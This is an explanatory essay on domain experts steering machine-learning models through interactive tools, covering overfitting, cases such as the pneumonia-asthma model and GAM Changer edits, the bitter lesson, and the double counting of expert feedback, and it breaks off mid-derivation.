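# Expert steering of machine-learning models through interactive tools: the case for and against

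## What it means for an expert to steer a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. A learning algorithm might work through the records of several hundred patients, some of whom developed diabetes, and produce a model that estimates the next patient's risk. Most people who build such models are ML practitioners, trained in algorithms and statistics. Interactive machine learning lets domain experts, who in this case know about diabetes but mostly aren't ML practitioners, take part in the building. They look at how the current model behaves, change its data, features or settings, and look again, usually many times. Any such change counts as steering, but reading the model's output and acting on it does not. Many of the tools come from visual analytics, a field that combines automatic analysis with charts the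 analyst can manipulate.

Without a tool of this kind, experts steer a model through meetings with the practitioners who build it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team of practitioners worked with biochemists on a taxonomy of proteins. The practitioners used an algorithm to group protein structures and showed the result to the biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that some group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters, recomputed the groups and brought them to the next meeting. Eventually they grew frustrated with this process and wrote algorithms that accepted such objections directly, so that a person could inspect many alternative groupings in one sitting.

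Ware, Frank and colleagues' *Interactive machine learning* (2000) used the term "interactive machine learning" for a tool in which people build a classifier themselves on a two-dimensional chart. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) brought the term into research on human-computer interaction. The paper presented Crayons, a program that learns to pick out an object in a picture, such as a hand, while the user paints over the parts it gets wrong.

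### Once round the loop

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) describes a tool for doctors and nurses that clearly illustrates the loop. It starts with an ordinary model trained on the medical records of female patients: glucose, blood pressure, body mass index, insulin, age, number of pregnancies and a few other measurements. A dashboard shows which measurements most influence the model's predictions, rules that approximate its decisions, the spread of values for each measurement and an estimate of data quality.

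Next the expert judges the data. These records contain many zeros, and a nurse knows that no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. The nurse can set a lower limit for that measurement to filter out the impossible values, or exclude a measurement altogether by unticking it. The algorithm then retrains the model on the edited data and the dashboard updates. The nurse may keep the change and look for another if accuracy has gone up, or try something else if it has gone down.

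Interactive machine learning proceeds in smaller, faster steps than the biochemists' meetings. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid (the model changes at once), focused (one aspect of it changes) and incremental (it changes only a little). People can therefore see what a particular action did, and can work by trial and error even if they know little about algorithms.

The steering loop is one part of a longer process. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) lists six activities: selecting features, selecting a type of model, steering, assessing quality, deciding when to stop, and transferring the finished model to the place where people will use it. Most studies examine only the steering and fix the rest in advance. In one experiment covered in the review, some participants completed the loop only once or twice and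 preferred to spend their effort on labelling each example carefully.

### Where a person can act

Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017), in *What you see is what you can change*, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, sort the existing tools partly by the point at which a person can intervene. The main points are these:

- Labels, the right answers attached to the training examples. A Crayons user who sees that the program has missed the edge of the hand paints over that edge, and so supplies new labels exactly where the classifier was failing.
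- Training examples. The nurse who excludes records with impossible blood pressures changes what the model learns from without touching any label.
- Features, the input variables. FeatureInsight, a tool for classifying text, displays documents that the model put in the wrong category, and the user adds words that would have told them apart.
- Model structure. A decision tree is a branching series of questions ("is glucose above 140?") that ends in a prediction. In BaobabView an expert can split or merge branches and move the thresholds.
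- Settings, which practitioners call hyperparameters. The number of groups a clustering algorithm should look for is one, and the size of the correction a neural network makes at each training step is another. The system in *Interactive Training* (2025) lets a person or an AI agent change such settings while the network is still training.
- The choice among finished models. BEAMES trains a whole batch of models that predict a number, varying the algorithm and the settings, and the user picks one after comparing their errors.

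Tools support some of these points more than others. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers on visual tools from ten years of the main visualization conference. Of 118 workflows for developing models, 39 involved changing settings, 28 changing features, 25 selecting samples and 20 editing data. Fewer involved changing the model's architecture, its algorithm or the goal it optimises. So the typical tool lets a person adjust a model whose basic design somebody else has already fixed. In 28 of the 184 papers, the person only looks at the model and takes no reported action.

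Outside visualization research, the expert's role is often even smaller. *Beyond Labels* (2026) argues that most human-in-the-loop methods limit experts to yes-or-no labels, even though people are good at comparing things. It proposes asking experts to rank items or pick the best example instead.

### Who steers, and when

Domain experts and data scientists tend to miss different things. Sacha and colleagues observe that data scientists can train specialised models but may overlook anomalies in how the data was generated or collected. Domain experts may know about those anomalies but overlook important properties of a model that they treat as an off-the-shelf box. This is one reason to involve experts, but also a reason to doubt that they can steer a model alone. It also means that a result from one group may not hold for the other. According to Xing and colleagues, the visual tools of 2016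 to 2020 were mostly designed for developers, and end users, including domain experts, became prominent only from 2021.

How much control the person has varies too. In active learning, the algorithm picks the examples and the person answers questions about them. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but people dislike it. In a robot-teaching study that Amershi and colleagues discuss, some participants admitted that the stream of questions made them stop paying attention to what they were teaching. In interactive machine learning, the person mostly takes the initiative, and may correct predictions or adjust inputs as well as label examples. In machine teaching, the domain expert goes further and plans the training, for instance by deciding the order of the tasks.

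Whether an expert is steering a model also depends on when they intervene. The nurse who filters out impossible records is steering, because this changes the model for every later patient. A nurse on a ward who disbelieves the finished model's risk score and orders a blood test anyway is also exercising human oversight, but this isn't steering because it changes only one decision and leaves the model as it was.

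Language models have made this distinction less clear. Users now shape what a model does by rewriting its instructions, without changing the underlying model. Xing and colleagues found no language prompts in the visual tools of 2016 to 2021 and rapid growth in their use afterwards, while the share of tools devoted purely to development fell from roughly 80% to roughly 50%. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), eight experts in healthcare, education, law and the evaluation of language models worked with Attune, a tool in which a language model scores material against written criteria. They sampled the scores, refined the criteria, and made further adjustments through direct edits and chat. Changing a criterion can alter every later score, so in practice this is closer to the nurse at the dashboard than to the nurse on the ward.

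### Training, development and test sets

Whether any of this improves a model depends on which data we use to measure it. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home, and has 100 old records. The algorithm learns from 60 of them, the training set. After each change to the model, the team checks it on another 20, the development set. The team leaves the last 20, the test set, unused until the work is finished.

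The first model gets 48 of the 60 training patients right, or 80%. Someone then notices that four of the patients it got wrong had all gone home on a Tuesday with a broken wrist and had all come back to hospital. Adding a special rule for such patients raises the score to 52 of 60, or 87%. But the link with Tuesdays is a coincidence, so the rule won't help with new patients and will occasionally do harm. This is called overfitting, which means that the model has fitted accidents of the training data. A flexible algorithm can find any number of these coincidences by itself, and so can a person with a good chart.

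The development set catches this sort of mistake, because the same coincidence is unlikely to turn up in 20 other patients. It wears out with use, however. Say the model's real accuracy on new patients is 75%, so that it should get about 15 of the 20 right, and the team tries twenty changes, none of which makes any real difference. Each version has about a 9% chance of scoring 18 or more by luck. If the luck of each version were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the twenty would do so is

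$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{20} \approx 0.85.$$

The team keeps that version and believes it is right 90% of the time, but on the test set they should expect about 15 out of 20 again. Real versions of a model resemble one another and real development sets are usually larger, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The test set gives an unbiased figure only because nobody has used it to choose anything.

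Dudley and Kristensson mention a participant who used EnsembleMatrix, an interactive tool for combining several classifiers, to build the model with the highest training accuracy, but it did poorly on the test set. They also report on CueFlik, which lets people teach an image search engine a concept such as "scenic". When its designers added a plot of the model's reliability, users began to treat raising the plotted reliability as the main objective. Users also tended to keep working for some time after their model had peaked.

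### What the tools display

Some charts in these tools, such as a histogram of patients' ages, describe the data, and others report the model's performance. A visual explanation is a chart or highlighted image that is supposed to show why the model gives the outputs it does.

The most common type of explanation for tabular data is a set of feature-importance bars. The diabetes dashboard computes its bars with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. A long bar for glucose means that glucose strongly affects this model's predictions, but it doesn't show what causes diabetes. The dashboard also displays decision rules, which come from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one.

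The usual display for images is a heatmap. Class activation maps, which Yuan and colleagues mention, colour the part of an image to which the classification is sensitive. If a model classifies an X-ray as abnormal, a radiologist may feel reassured when the warm colours lie over a shadow on the lung, but probably not when they lie over a label in the corner of the film.

A model may represent each item by hundreds of numbers. A projection method such as t-SNE reduces these to two coordinates, so that items the model treats as similar tend to land close together on a two-dimensional map. In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) used a mock-up of such a map to find out how 20 data analysts would want to steer a model from it. Each of 50 films was a dot, coloured by the genre the model predicted. A small dot meant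 low confidence, and a red outline meant that the prediction and the label disagreed. *Die Hard*, for example, had the label "holiday" and the prediction "action".

An expert can also use a map like this to steer the model, though it is not always obvious what moving a point does. An expert who drags *Die Hard* over to the holiday films might mean that its predicted genre is wrong. But in Dis-Function, one of the tools that Sacha and colleagues describe, dragging points teaches the model a new measure of similarity, which affects all the other points as well.

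These displays only represent the model. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes, and a display can be clear and persuasive without being very faithful.

### Two questions

The first question is whether steering improves a model on data it has not seen, beyond correcting the case on the screen. All eight experts in *From Attribution to Action* (2026) corrected both of the failures they were shown in an image model, but the paper acknowledges that showing overall improvement would require testing on a whole dataset. "Better" can also mean something other than accuracy. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) compared users' ratings of their models with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests the model on it. The two did not always agree, even when users cared a lot about how the model would do on new inputs.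 Some of those users may have known something the score did not measure, and others may have misjudged their models.

That possibility raises the other question of whether the displays cause people to misjudge a model. Over-trust is having more confidence in a model than its quality justifies, and over-reliance is following its output when it is wrong. A nurse using the diabetes dashboard could do either. If the bars are misleading, the nurse may also remove the wrong measurement, which will make the next model worse.

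## The arguments for and against expert steering

The best-known argument for expert steering is that experts know things the data do not contain. Its standard example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as safer if they also had asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain how this came about. In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

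The project also tried an algorithm that produces readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that helps decide who gets a bed can't be allowed to use this pattern, or it would send home patients who need that care.

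The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they still chose logistic regression over the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

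The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 features per patient, from age to X-ray findings, but none records how intensively the hospital treated the patient. A doctor can supply that missing fact, but an ordinary test set can't, because the asthma patients in it went to intensive care too. Removing the asthma pattern may even lower the test score. Whether an edit makes the model better on unseen data therefore depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

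### Editing a model's curves

Some models are much easier to repair than others. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_1$ might be the curve for age. Raising any curve's value by 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Because the terms are added together, a person can flatten the asthma curve without changing the age curve.

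Caruana and colleagues trained a model of this type, with a few extra terms for pairs of features, on 14,199 patients from the 1990s project. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are hard to read, so making the model readable did not worsen its predictions here. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing anything.

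*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making this kind of repair. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it or forces it to rise steadily. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients or for a subgroup, and records each edit with the reason for it, so that anyone can undo it later.

A physician on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, built from the records of 26,564 children. The model showed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician smoothed the peak away. The physician also flattened a dip in risk between 103°F and 104°F, which perhaps appeared because doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The model also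 predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure than for those with moderately low pressure. Many of the extreme readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician raised their predicted risk because a false alarm is better than a missed case of sepsis.

In the pneumonia session, a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. The researcher removed the effect of asthma entirely, which gave asthma patients an average risk. If asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, as Caruana and colleagues say it does, that risk is still too low. The physician could tell that the model's estimate was too low but not by how much, and Wang and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to find the right number.

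Both sessions show that clinicians can find patterns they object to and have them changed within minutes. They are weaker evidence that the changes were right. In each session the team loaded 5,000 records from the training data, so they could not rely on the accuracy panel to detect overfitting. Accuracy on old records also does not show whether a repair like the asthma edit helps patients, for the reason already given.

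### When data are scarce

Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, accepts that automatic methods do very well with plenty of data, but medicine often has too little. CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes, affects about 5 people in 100,000, so no hospital will ever have many cases to learn from. Holzinger argues that people are good at learning from a few examples and at applying what they know from one situation to another. Doctors can also make reliable diagnoses without being able to state the rules they follow. A programmer can't write those rules down, but a doctor might be able to correct a model as it learns.

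A small calculation shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose ten patients with a rare disease have taken a drug and one has relapsed, a rate of 10%. A specialist in similar diseases expects 30%, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if it came from 20 other patients, 6 of whom relapsed. A standard way to combine the two is to pool the real patients with the imaginary ones:

$$\frac{1 + 6}{10 + 20} \approx 23\%$$

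With 10,000 real patients, of whom 1,000 relapsed, the same opinion would move the estimate only from 10% to 10.04%. The specialist has a great deal of influence only when data are scarce, which makes good experts more valuable and bad ones more harmful. The calculation also assumes that the opinion isn't based on the same ten patients, since they would then be counted twice.

Holzinger reported in 2016 that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive methods are effective, and practically none on how the interaction improves the algorithms. The reason Holzinger suggested is that experiments with experts are slow and hard to replicate, because researchers can't copy an expert the way they copy an algorithm.

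Even a large dataset can contain few examples of the cases a model needs to predict. Park, Megahed and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one IT company's past bids to predict whether it would win a contract at a given price. The models were over 90% accurate on deals outside the training data. But when the researchers raised the price of a single deal step by step, the predicted chance of winning first fell, as expected, then fluctuated or even rose at prices that past bids had rarely reached. Their method estimates how well the training data cover each new case and gives the expert's judgment more weight where coverage is poor.

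The results came much closer to the experts' judgment and lost little accuracy. However, the score Park and colleagues designed for the comparison improves with agreement with the experts, so a good score doesn't show that the experts were right. They very probably were in this example, since raising a price seldom wins customers. It is less clear what to do when an expert's belief is more debatable.

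### Too few people who can build models

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argue that a single person who knows the field should build the model, using a tool that hides the algorithm much as a programming language hides the workings of the processor. They estimate that the world has tens of thousands of machine-learning experts, hundreds of thousands of data scientists and tens of millions of domain experts. Millions of small jobs could use a model, such as helping a paralegal search through hundreds of thousands of briefs. In the usual process, the person with the problem writes labelling guidelines, outside workers label perhaps 50,000 examples, a machine-learning expert chooses the algorithm and engineers adjust the features. One round takes weeks.

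Their "teacher" does more than label examples. A person teaching a model to recognise web pages about gardening may at first include botanical gardens and later decide to leave them out. With ordinary labels, the teacher then has to find and relabel every such page. If the teacher has made botanical gardens a separate sub-concept, a single change excludes all those pages.

This argument is mainly about quantity. Simard and colleagues concede that their generic approach will always perform worse than an algorithm that an expert has tuned for a particular job. If the paralegal would otherwise have no model, a mediocre one may be well worth having. But a hospital that already employs good practitioners can't infer from the shortage that its nurses would build a better model. The shortage may also ease, since AI agents can now do some of this work, including the expert's part.

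Simard and colleagues make one strong claim about quality, which is that features chosen by a teacher are "immune to over-training" because the teacher chooses them for what they mean. A person teaching a model to spot recipes would prefer the word "recipe" to the word "the", even if "the" happened to do better on the training set. The claim is right for a teacher who writes down the features before seeing any results. But in the paper's own procedure, the teacher looks for an example that the model gets wrong, adds it to the training set, and then adds or edits features until the model gets it right. These features do depend on the training data, and a teacher could easily add one that fixes a single training example but doesn't help on new ones. Simard and colleagues leave judging the finished model's quality outside the scope of their paper.

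### Benefit, distortion and cost

Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, offer a more abstract argument, which covers charts, algorithms and human decisions alike. They treat each step of an analysis as a way of reducing uncertainty, which they measure in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty is $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, and for $N$ equally likely possibilities this is just $\log_2 N$. The value of a step is then

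$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost}} = \frac{H(\text{before}) - H(\text{after}) - D}{\text{cost}}$$

The distortion $D$ measures how far a person's beliefs about the original possibilities would now be from the truth. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum q_i \log_2 (q_i/p_i)$, where $q_i$ are the beliefs and $p_i$ the true probabilities. The cost can be energy, time or money.

Suppose an algorithm could end up with any of 1,024 models, each equally likely to be the best. That is 10 bits of uncertainty. An expert who sorts the models into 64 families of 16 removes 4 bits, leaving 6. If the expert discards nothing and has no false beliefs about what each family contains, the distortion is zero and the benefit is the full 4 bits.

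Steering often excludes models instead of sorting them. If an expert keeps 64 models and discards the other 960, and everyone behaves as if the best model must be among the 64, the result depends on how likely it is to be there. The table assumes that the models within each group are equally likely to be the best.

| Chance that the best model is among the 64 | Bits before | Bits after | Distortion | Benefit |
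|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6.25%, as with a random choice | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 | −2.7 |

An expert who picks at random contributes nothing, even though the list of candidates becomes much shorter. An expert with a mistaken theory does harm and uses up working time as well. But in the first row, the expert scores 2 bits despite an even chance that the best model has been permanently removed. This shows a limit of the measure, which describes how the search has changed, not how well the final model will do on new patients.

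Chen and Golan also explain why a person might contribute something that more computing can't. A closed chain of automatic steps cannot add information about the original data, but a person can bring in knowledge from outside the chain, such as a doctor's knowledge of where the asthma patients went. Xing and colleagues, whose team includes Chen, apply this to building models. Every choice of technique or architecture narrows the search, but it may also exclude the promising options.

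The theory organises the debate well, but it had little experimental support when it appeared. *A Short Introduction to Information-Theoretic Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Chen, 2021) recounts that reviewers asked for an empirical study to prove the measure correct. Chen and Golan instead added a section on how one could falsify it, and the journal accepted the paper. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Data Intelligence* (Chen, 2018) mentions that researchers have since used the measure to explain why human-assisted workflows produced better models than automatic ones, but explaining a known result is an easier test than predicting a new one. The mathematics has also needed work, because the distortion grows without limit as the chance in the first column approaches zero. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) develops a version with a ceiling.

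### Accountability

Another reason to involve experts is that somebody has to answer for what a model does. Two of the data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had to remove odd patterns from their models because lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal. One of them described applicants phoning to demand an immediate explanation. A lender can hardly justify a refusal by saying that the model gives better scores to people with slightly more debt. A record of who changed which curve, and why, would also help an auditor.

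European law supports part of this argument. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024), providers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

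None of this obliges a provider to let domain experts steer. Article 14 deals with oversight of a system in use, so it protects the nurse who overrides a risk score on the ward, but a provider could comply without any nurse having worked on the training data. Someone who helped to build a model may well oversee it better, but that claim isn't in the law. Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

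### The bitter lesson

The most influential argument against building human knowledge into AI comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern that recurred several times over seventy years of research. Researchers build what they know into a program, which satisfies them and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the program is eventually overtaken by a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Search and self-play did the same in Go, and statistical learning displaced hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.

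Some examples and predictions in the literature favouring experts turned out to support Sutton. Holzinger gave protein folding as an example of a problem that needs people in the loop. Four years later, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the proteins in the field's main competition about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Just before large language models took off, Pinhanez (2019) argued in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* that deep learning was in its autumn and that winter was coming. In the pneumonia study, medical experts had carefully divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

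Simard and colleagues had already conceded that powerful algorithms or hardware may be the better strategy where labelled data are practically unlimited, as in computer vision or speech. They defended machine teaching for the many small problems where labels are scarce.

The asthma case suggests a stronger reply, which is that more records from the same hospitals would not correct the error, because they would reflect the same policy of sending asthma patients to intensive care. With a million patients, the model would only estimate asthma's apparent protective effect more precisely. Different data would help, such as records of treatment or an experiment that varied the care, but Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

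A defender of Sutton could answer that general methods can learn from more than hospital records. A language model trained on medical textbooks, which cover asthma and pneumonia, could flag the suspicious rule without a doctor. This weakens the case for relying on experts for general medical facts, but their knowledge of local facts is harder to replace. In the pneumonia data, for example, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero because the hospitals recorded normal rates as zero. No textbook contains that, although a careful analyst might work it out.

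Experts can also contribute value judgements, which Sutton's argument doesn't address. The physician who preferred false alarms to missed sepsis was judging what matters, a question that more data can't settle. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the other direction, because false alarms do more damage there. Somebody has to make this choice, and although it could be the doctor, one could equally argue for the patients or the hospital's board.

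### Experts who are wrong, disagree or have no time

Experts are less reliable than a simple account of the asthma rule suggests. Pinhanez wants experts to build models themselves, but writes that people who label data get bored, make frequent mistakes and change their concepts as they go. Pinhanez adds that knowledge in health, law and science is often in dispute, and proposes that whole communities of experts teach a system and argue out their differences. The paper's example, an assistant that nutritionists build for people with diabetes, is hypothetical.

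Wang and colleagues saw disagreement when seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. The model's score for repaying rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and then fell between 8% and 40%. Five participants thought the initial rise made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five still removed it, one to keep the curve simple and the other because a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth refused to change it without asking a finance expert. That participant also said that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues agree that their safeguards can't rule out overfitting, harmful bias or deliberate manipulation.

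It is also too easy to explain a curve after seeing it. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. They suggest that overfitting or unusually good genes may explain the drop in risk above 100. These explanations are all plausible, and the right edit depends on which is true. For another jump, at 86, they sensibly propose retraining the model on different patients to see whether the jump remains. If it disappears, it was noise and needs no explanation, but if it remains, an expert may be able to say whether it comes from biology or from the way hospitals treat people.

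However, leaving the model alone doesn't remove human judgement. The asthma pattern resulted from thousands of decisions by doctors about whom to send to intensive care. An unedited model repeats the effects of those decisions, with no record of the reasons behind them.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Sacha and colleagues observe that pairing domain experts with data scientists improves an analysis but makes it much more costly. The sepsis session occupied a physician and three researchers for a model with 90 features. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission that has 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, a doctor would need 74 hours to review it once. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, since a few usually matter far more than the rest. But a pattern that endangers a small group of patients may hardly affect the model's overall accuracy, and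 would then appear near the bottom of the list. They also mention sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which would make such a pattern easier to find.

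## How expert feedback can count the same data twice

An expert's opinion adds nothing to a set of records if the expert formed it by looking at those records. Interactive tools make it easy to count such an opinion as new evidence. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) describe how this happens in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. The expert sees the training data or a statistic computed from them and then gives an opinion, which the algorithm treats as independent evidence. Part of that opinion may repeat what the expert has just seen. This double use of data makes the model too confident in patterns in the data, including accidental ones.

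*Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and Kaski, 2016) presents a tool with this structure. It predicts the star ratings of reviews from their words, and starts by drawing a map on which words lie close together if they occur in the same reviews. Ten students marked pairs of words as similar or dissimilar in what they implied about the rating. The tool turned these judgements into starting assumptions for a model, which then learned from the same reviews. The map showed nothing about the ratings, so the double counting was probably mild, and the students' judgements reduced the model's error on unseen reviews. However, the map had no statistically reliable advantage over a plain list of words, which showed the students no data.

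Checking each change on a development set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Daee and colleagues point out that once a person reacts to the results, the development set is effectively another training set, and that the risk grows with the person's freedom to make changes.

### Separating the person's knowledge from the display

Daee and colleagues propose inferring what the person knew before seeing the display, and giving the model only that. Suppose a model has to estimate whether the phrase "buy this" helps to predict a review's rating. It uses the training data to compute a probability $m$ that the phrase is relevant, and $m$ is shown to the person. The person also knows something about the phrase from elsewhere. Let $A$ be the probability of having that outside knowledge if the phrase is relevant, and $B$ the probability of having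 it if the phrase is irrelevant. Only the ratio of $A$ to $B$ matters, so we can scale them to add up to 1. Then $A = 0.5$ means that the person knows nothing useful about whether the phrase is relevant.

If the person combines the two sources by Bayes' theorem, the answer $a$ will be

$$a = \frac{A\,m}{A\,m + B\,(1-m)}$$

The tool knows $a$ and $m$ and needs $A$. By the formula, $A$ is proportional to $a/m$, the person's answer divided by the displayed probability, and $B$ is proportional to $(1-a)/(1-m)$. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives

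$$A = \frac{a/m}{a/m + (1-a)/(1-m)}$$

Suppose the machine shows 0.70 and the person answers 0.77. Then $a/m$ is 1.10 and $(1-a)/(1-m)$ is about 0.77, so the person's own evidence is $1.10/1.87 \approx 0.59$, only slightly better than knowing nothing. Combining 0.59 with the machine's 0.70 gives 0.77 again. A tool that treats the 0.77 as independent evidence combines it with the 0.70 a second time and gets about 0.89.

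The error gets worse if the tool repeats the process. If someone who knows nothing about the phrase agrees with whatever the machine shows, the uncorrected estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.84 after one round, 0.97 after two and 0.999 after three. The corrected estimate stays at 0.70.

### The experiment with kitchen reviews

Daee and colleagues tested the correction on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Their model predicted ratings of one to five stars from 824 words and two-word phrases. They trained it on only 500 reviews, fewer than the number of features, and kept 4,649 for testing. They recruited 48 students and researchers, who used sliders to estimate the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant. The team excluded three people who had skipped most of the questions or finished in under three minutes.

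Each slider started at the model's estimate for 22 of the remaining 45 participants and at 0 for the other 23, who therefore saw nothing the model had learned. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and real ratings.

| Source of feedback | Error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| People who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| People who saw estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 |
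| People who saw estimates, corrected | 1.705 |

These results favour involving people. Even uncorrected feedback improved the model's predictions on new reviews, so double counting reduced the benefit of the participants' knowledge but did not eliminate it. The correction made the improvement about 40% larger and helped for all 22 participants. But the effects are modest, with the typical (root-mean-square) error falling from 1.35 stars to 1.31. The experiment also used only one random split of the reviews and one round of feedback, and data were so scarce that almost any sensible advice might have helped.

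It is less certain that the correction worked for the reason Daee and colleagues give. Twelve of the 22 participants said they had considered the machine's estimates for some answers, and their models gained more on average, as the theory predicts. But the models of the other ten, who said they had mostly not considered the estimates, gained too. Those participants may have been influenced without noticing. Or the model may have been giving people's answers too much weight anyway, and the correction may have helped partly by weakening answers that agreed with the model. Comparing the correction with a version that gave every answer less weight would have helped to settle this.

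The correlations also suggest that the correction removed too much. The answers of people who saw the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.46 with those estimates. After the correction this fell to about zero, which Daee and colleagues take as a sign of success. But the answers of people who had *not* seen the estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, because the answers and the estimates both partly reflect which words matter. An ideal correction would presumably have preserved that agreement.

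### Do people reason this way?

The derivation assumes that people combine the displayed number with their own knowledge exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. The published averages for individual keywords allow a rough check of this assumption. In the table below, the fourth column applies the formula to the average answer of people who saw the estimate. If the assumption holds, the values in that column should be close to those in the last column, which gives the average answer of people who saw no estimate.

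| Keyword | Machine's estimate | Answer after seeing it | Own evidence by the formula | Answer without seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy this | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| good | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| disappointed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The formula does reasonably well for the first three and badly for "disappointed". By Bayes' theorem, someone who already thinks the word is probably relevant and then sees 0.99 should give an answer above 0.99. People answered 0.96, which counts as evidence against the word under the correction. The effect is small in practice because the final estimate is still about 0.96. The comparison is also crude, since it uses group averages and these keywords are among the ten on which the two groups differed most clearly.

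Daee and colleagues acknowledge that sliders are prone to anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it, even if that number is uninformative. Even the group that saw no estimates had an anchor, because their sliders started at 0. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) avoided this in their experiment by using a slider with no preset position.

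How much anchoring matters depends on the weight people give to the display. Write a probability $p$ as odds, $p/(1-p)$. If a person gives the display a weight $w$, where 1 is the Bayesian amount, then

$$\text{own odds} = \frac{\text{answer odds}}{(\text{displayed odds})^{w}}$$

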